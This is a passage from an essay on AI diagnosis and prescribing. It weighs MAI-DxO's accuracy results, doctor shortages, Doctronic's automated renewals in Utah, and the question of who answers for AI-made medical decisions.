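The evidence that AI can diagnose accurately has become strong. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. In more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.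 The emergency result matters more for ordinary care, because few patients have diseases as rare as those in the journal cases.

The very hard cases were also somewhat unfair to the physicians, since a generalist would normally call a specialist. A simulated patient also leaves out much of the work, because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded the findings correctly. A real patient may forget a symptom, hide how much they drink or look much sicker than their test results suggest. Every published case also has a diagnosis that somebody eventually confirmed, while many real patients get better before anyone finds out what was wrong. The study is therefore evidence about diagnosis from good information, and much weaker evidence about choosing treatment.

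How much a clinician's review adds depends on the task. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. By the accuracy formula from that discussion, a reviewer who wrongly overturned 10% of MAI-DxO's correct answers on the very hard cases would have to fix nearly half of its errors to keep accuracy the same. Physicians who solve 36% of such cases may find that difficult, although recognising a wrong answer is often easier than finding the right one. But for mammograms and prescription renewals, nobody has shown that removing the clinician is harmless.

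Clinicians are scarce. Doctronic's proposal cites a report that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county. This is the best part of the argument, because where patients would otherwise get no care, the AI can help without being better than a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes a blog post in which Doctronic's founders called the status quo "the biggest risk".

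The shortage of doctors justifies less than the founders want, though. It supports using AI in a county with no doctor, or in a hospital with no radiologist at night, but Doctronic also serves patients in Salt Lake City. The shortage also isn't the whole problem. Matt Pavelle, the other founder, attributes about 30% of the harm from missed medication to friction in getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal doesn't help them.

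The argument also depends on the AI identifying the cases it can't handle. IDx-DR, ChestLink and Doctronic all pass doubtful cases to a person, and this is probably their most important safeguard. The safeguard fails when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and once doctors review only a sample of cases, most of these errors will reach patients.

### Choices without a correct answer

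Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI may match or exceed doctors at diagnosis. In a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that managing a patient's care is different. It means choosing which risks the patient should accept, and that choice has no single correct answer. Good doctors often depart from the guideline, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

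Suppose an 84-year-old woman takes apixaban to prevent a stroke and has begun to fall at home. The drug lowers her risk of a stroke but makes a bleed after a fall more dangerous. An AI could estimate both risks better than her doctor. Whether she should continue depends on how much she fears a stroke or a bleed, whether she lives alone and whether anyone can make her home safer. Apixaban is on Doctronic's list, so a renewal that looks routine can involve this choice. The AI should pass her to a doctor if she mentions the falls, but she may not think to mention them.

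This reply is persuasive about treatment but much weaker against ChestLink, because whether an X-ray shows an abnormality doesn't depend on what the patient wants. A rule that required a doctor's approval for both decisions would use her scarce time on reading X-rays, where her knowledge of the patient matters less.

Parsons and Rodman also argue that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That is true, but not always good for the patient. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may order an unnecessary scan. Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it. A doctor who signs 50 AI outputs without reading them doesn't meet this condition, and neither do many current arrangements.

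### Whether anyone else could answer for the decision

A company can be made to pay compensation or lose its permission to operate, even if its software has nothing to lose. It can also correct an error for every patient at once, which no individual doctor can do. At least one developer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for a narrow task with a measured error rate. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether a company in this position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

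A company is worse at the other part of accountability. It can explain its error rate to the woman who falls, but it doesn't know her, won't see her next month and may earn more if she renews. It could also go bankrupt, so its promise to pay is reliable only if its insurance would cover the claim.

A supervising doctor could supply some of what is missing. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month and doctors reviewed 5–10% of them, reading those 500 to 1,000 cases at five minutes each would take about 42 to 83 hours a month, which one or two doctors could manage. A supervisor with that workload could reasonably take responsibility for which drugs are on the list, when the AI must escalate a case, and what she does when the sample reveals a problem. The company would have to take responsibility for each renewal she never saw, because she could not honestly answer for it.

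Neither text clearly assigns the supervisor that role. ALEC's bill makes the medical director responsible for overseeing safety but specifies that the position doesn't by itself make her liable for the AI's outputs. Utah's agreement goes further and protects a named prescriber even if she does nothing. Utah could fix this without ending the pilots, by protecting only doctors who carry out the reviews the agreement requires.
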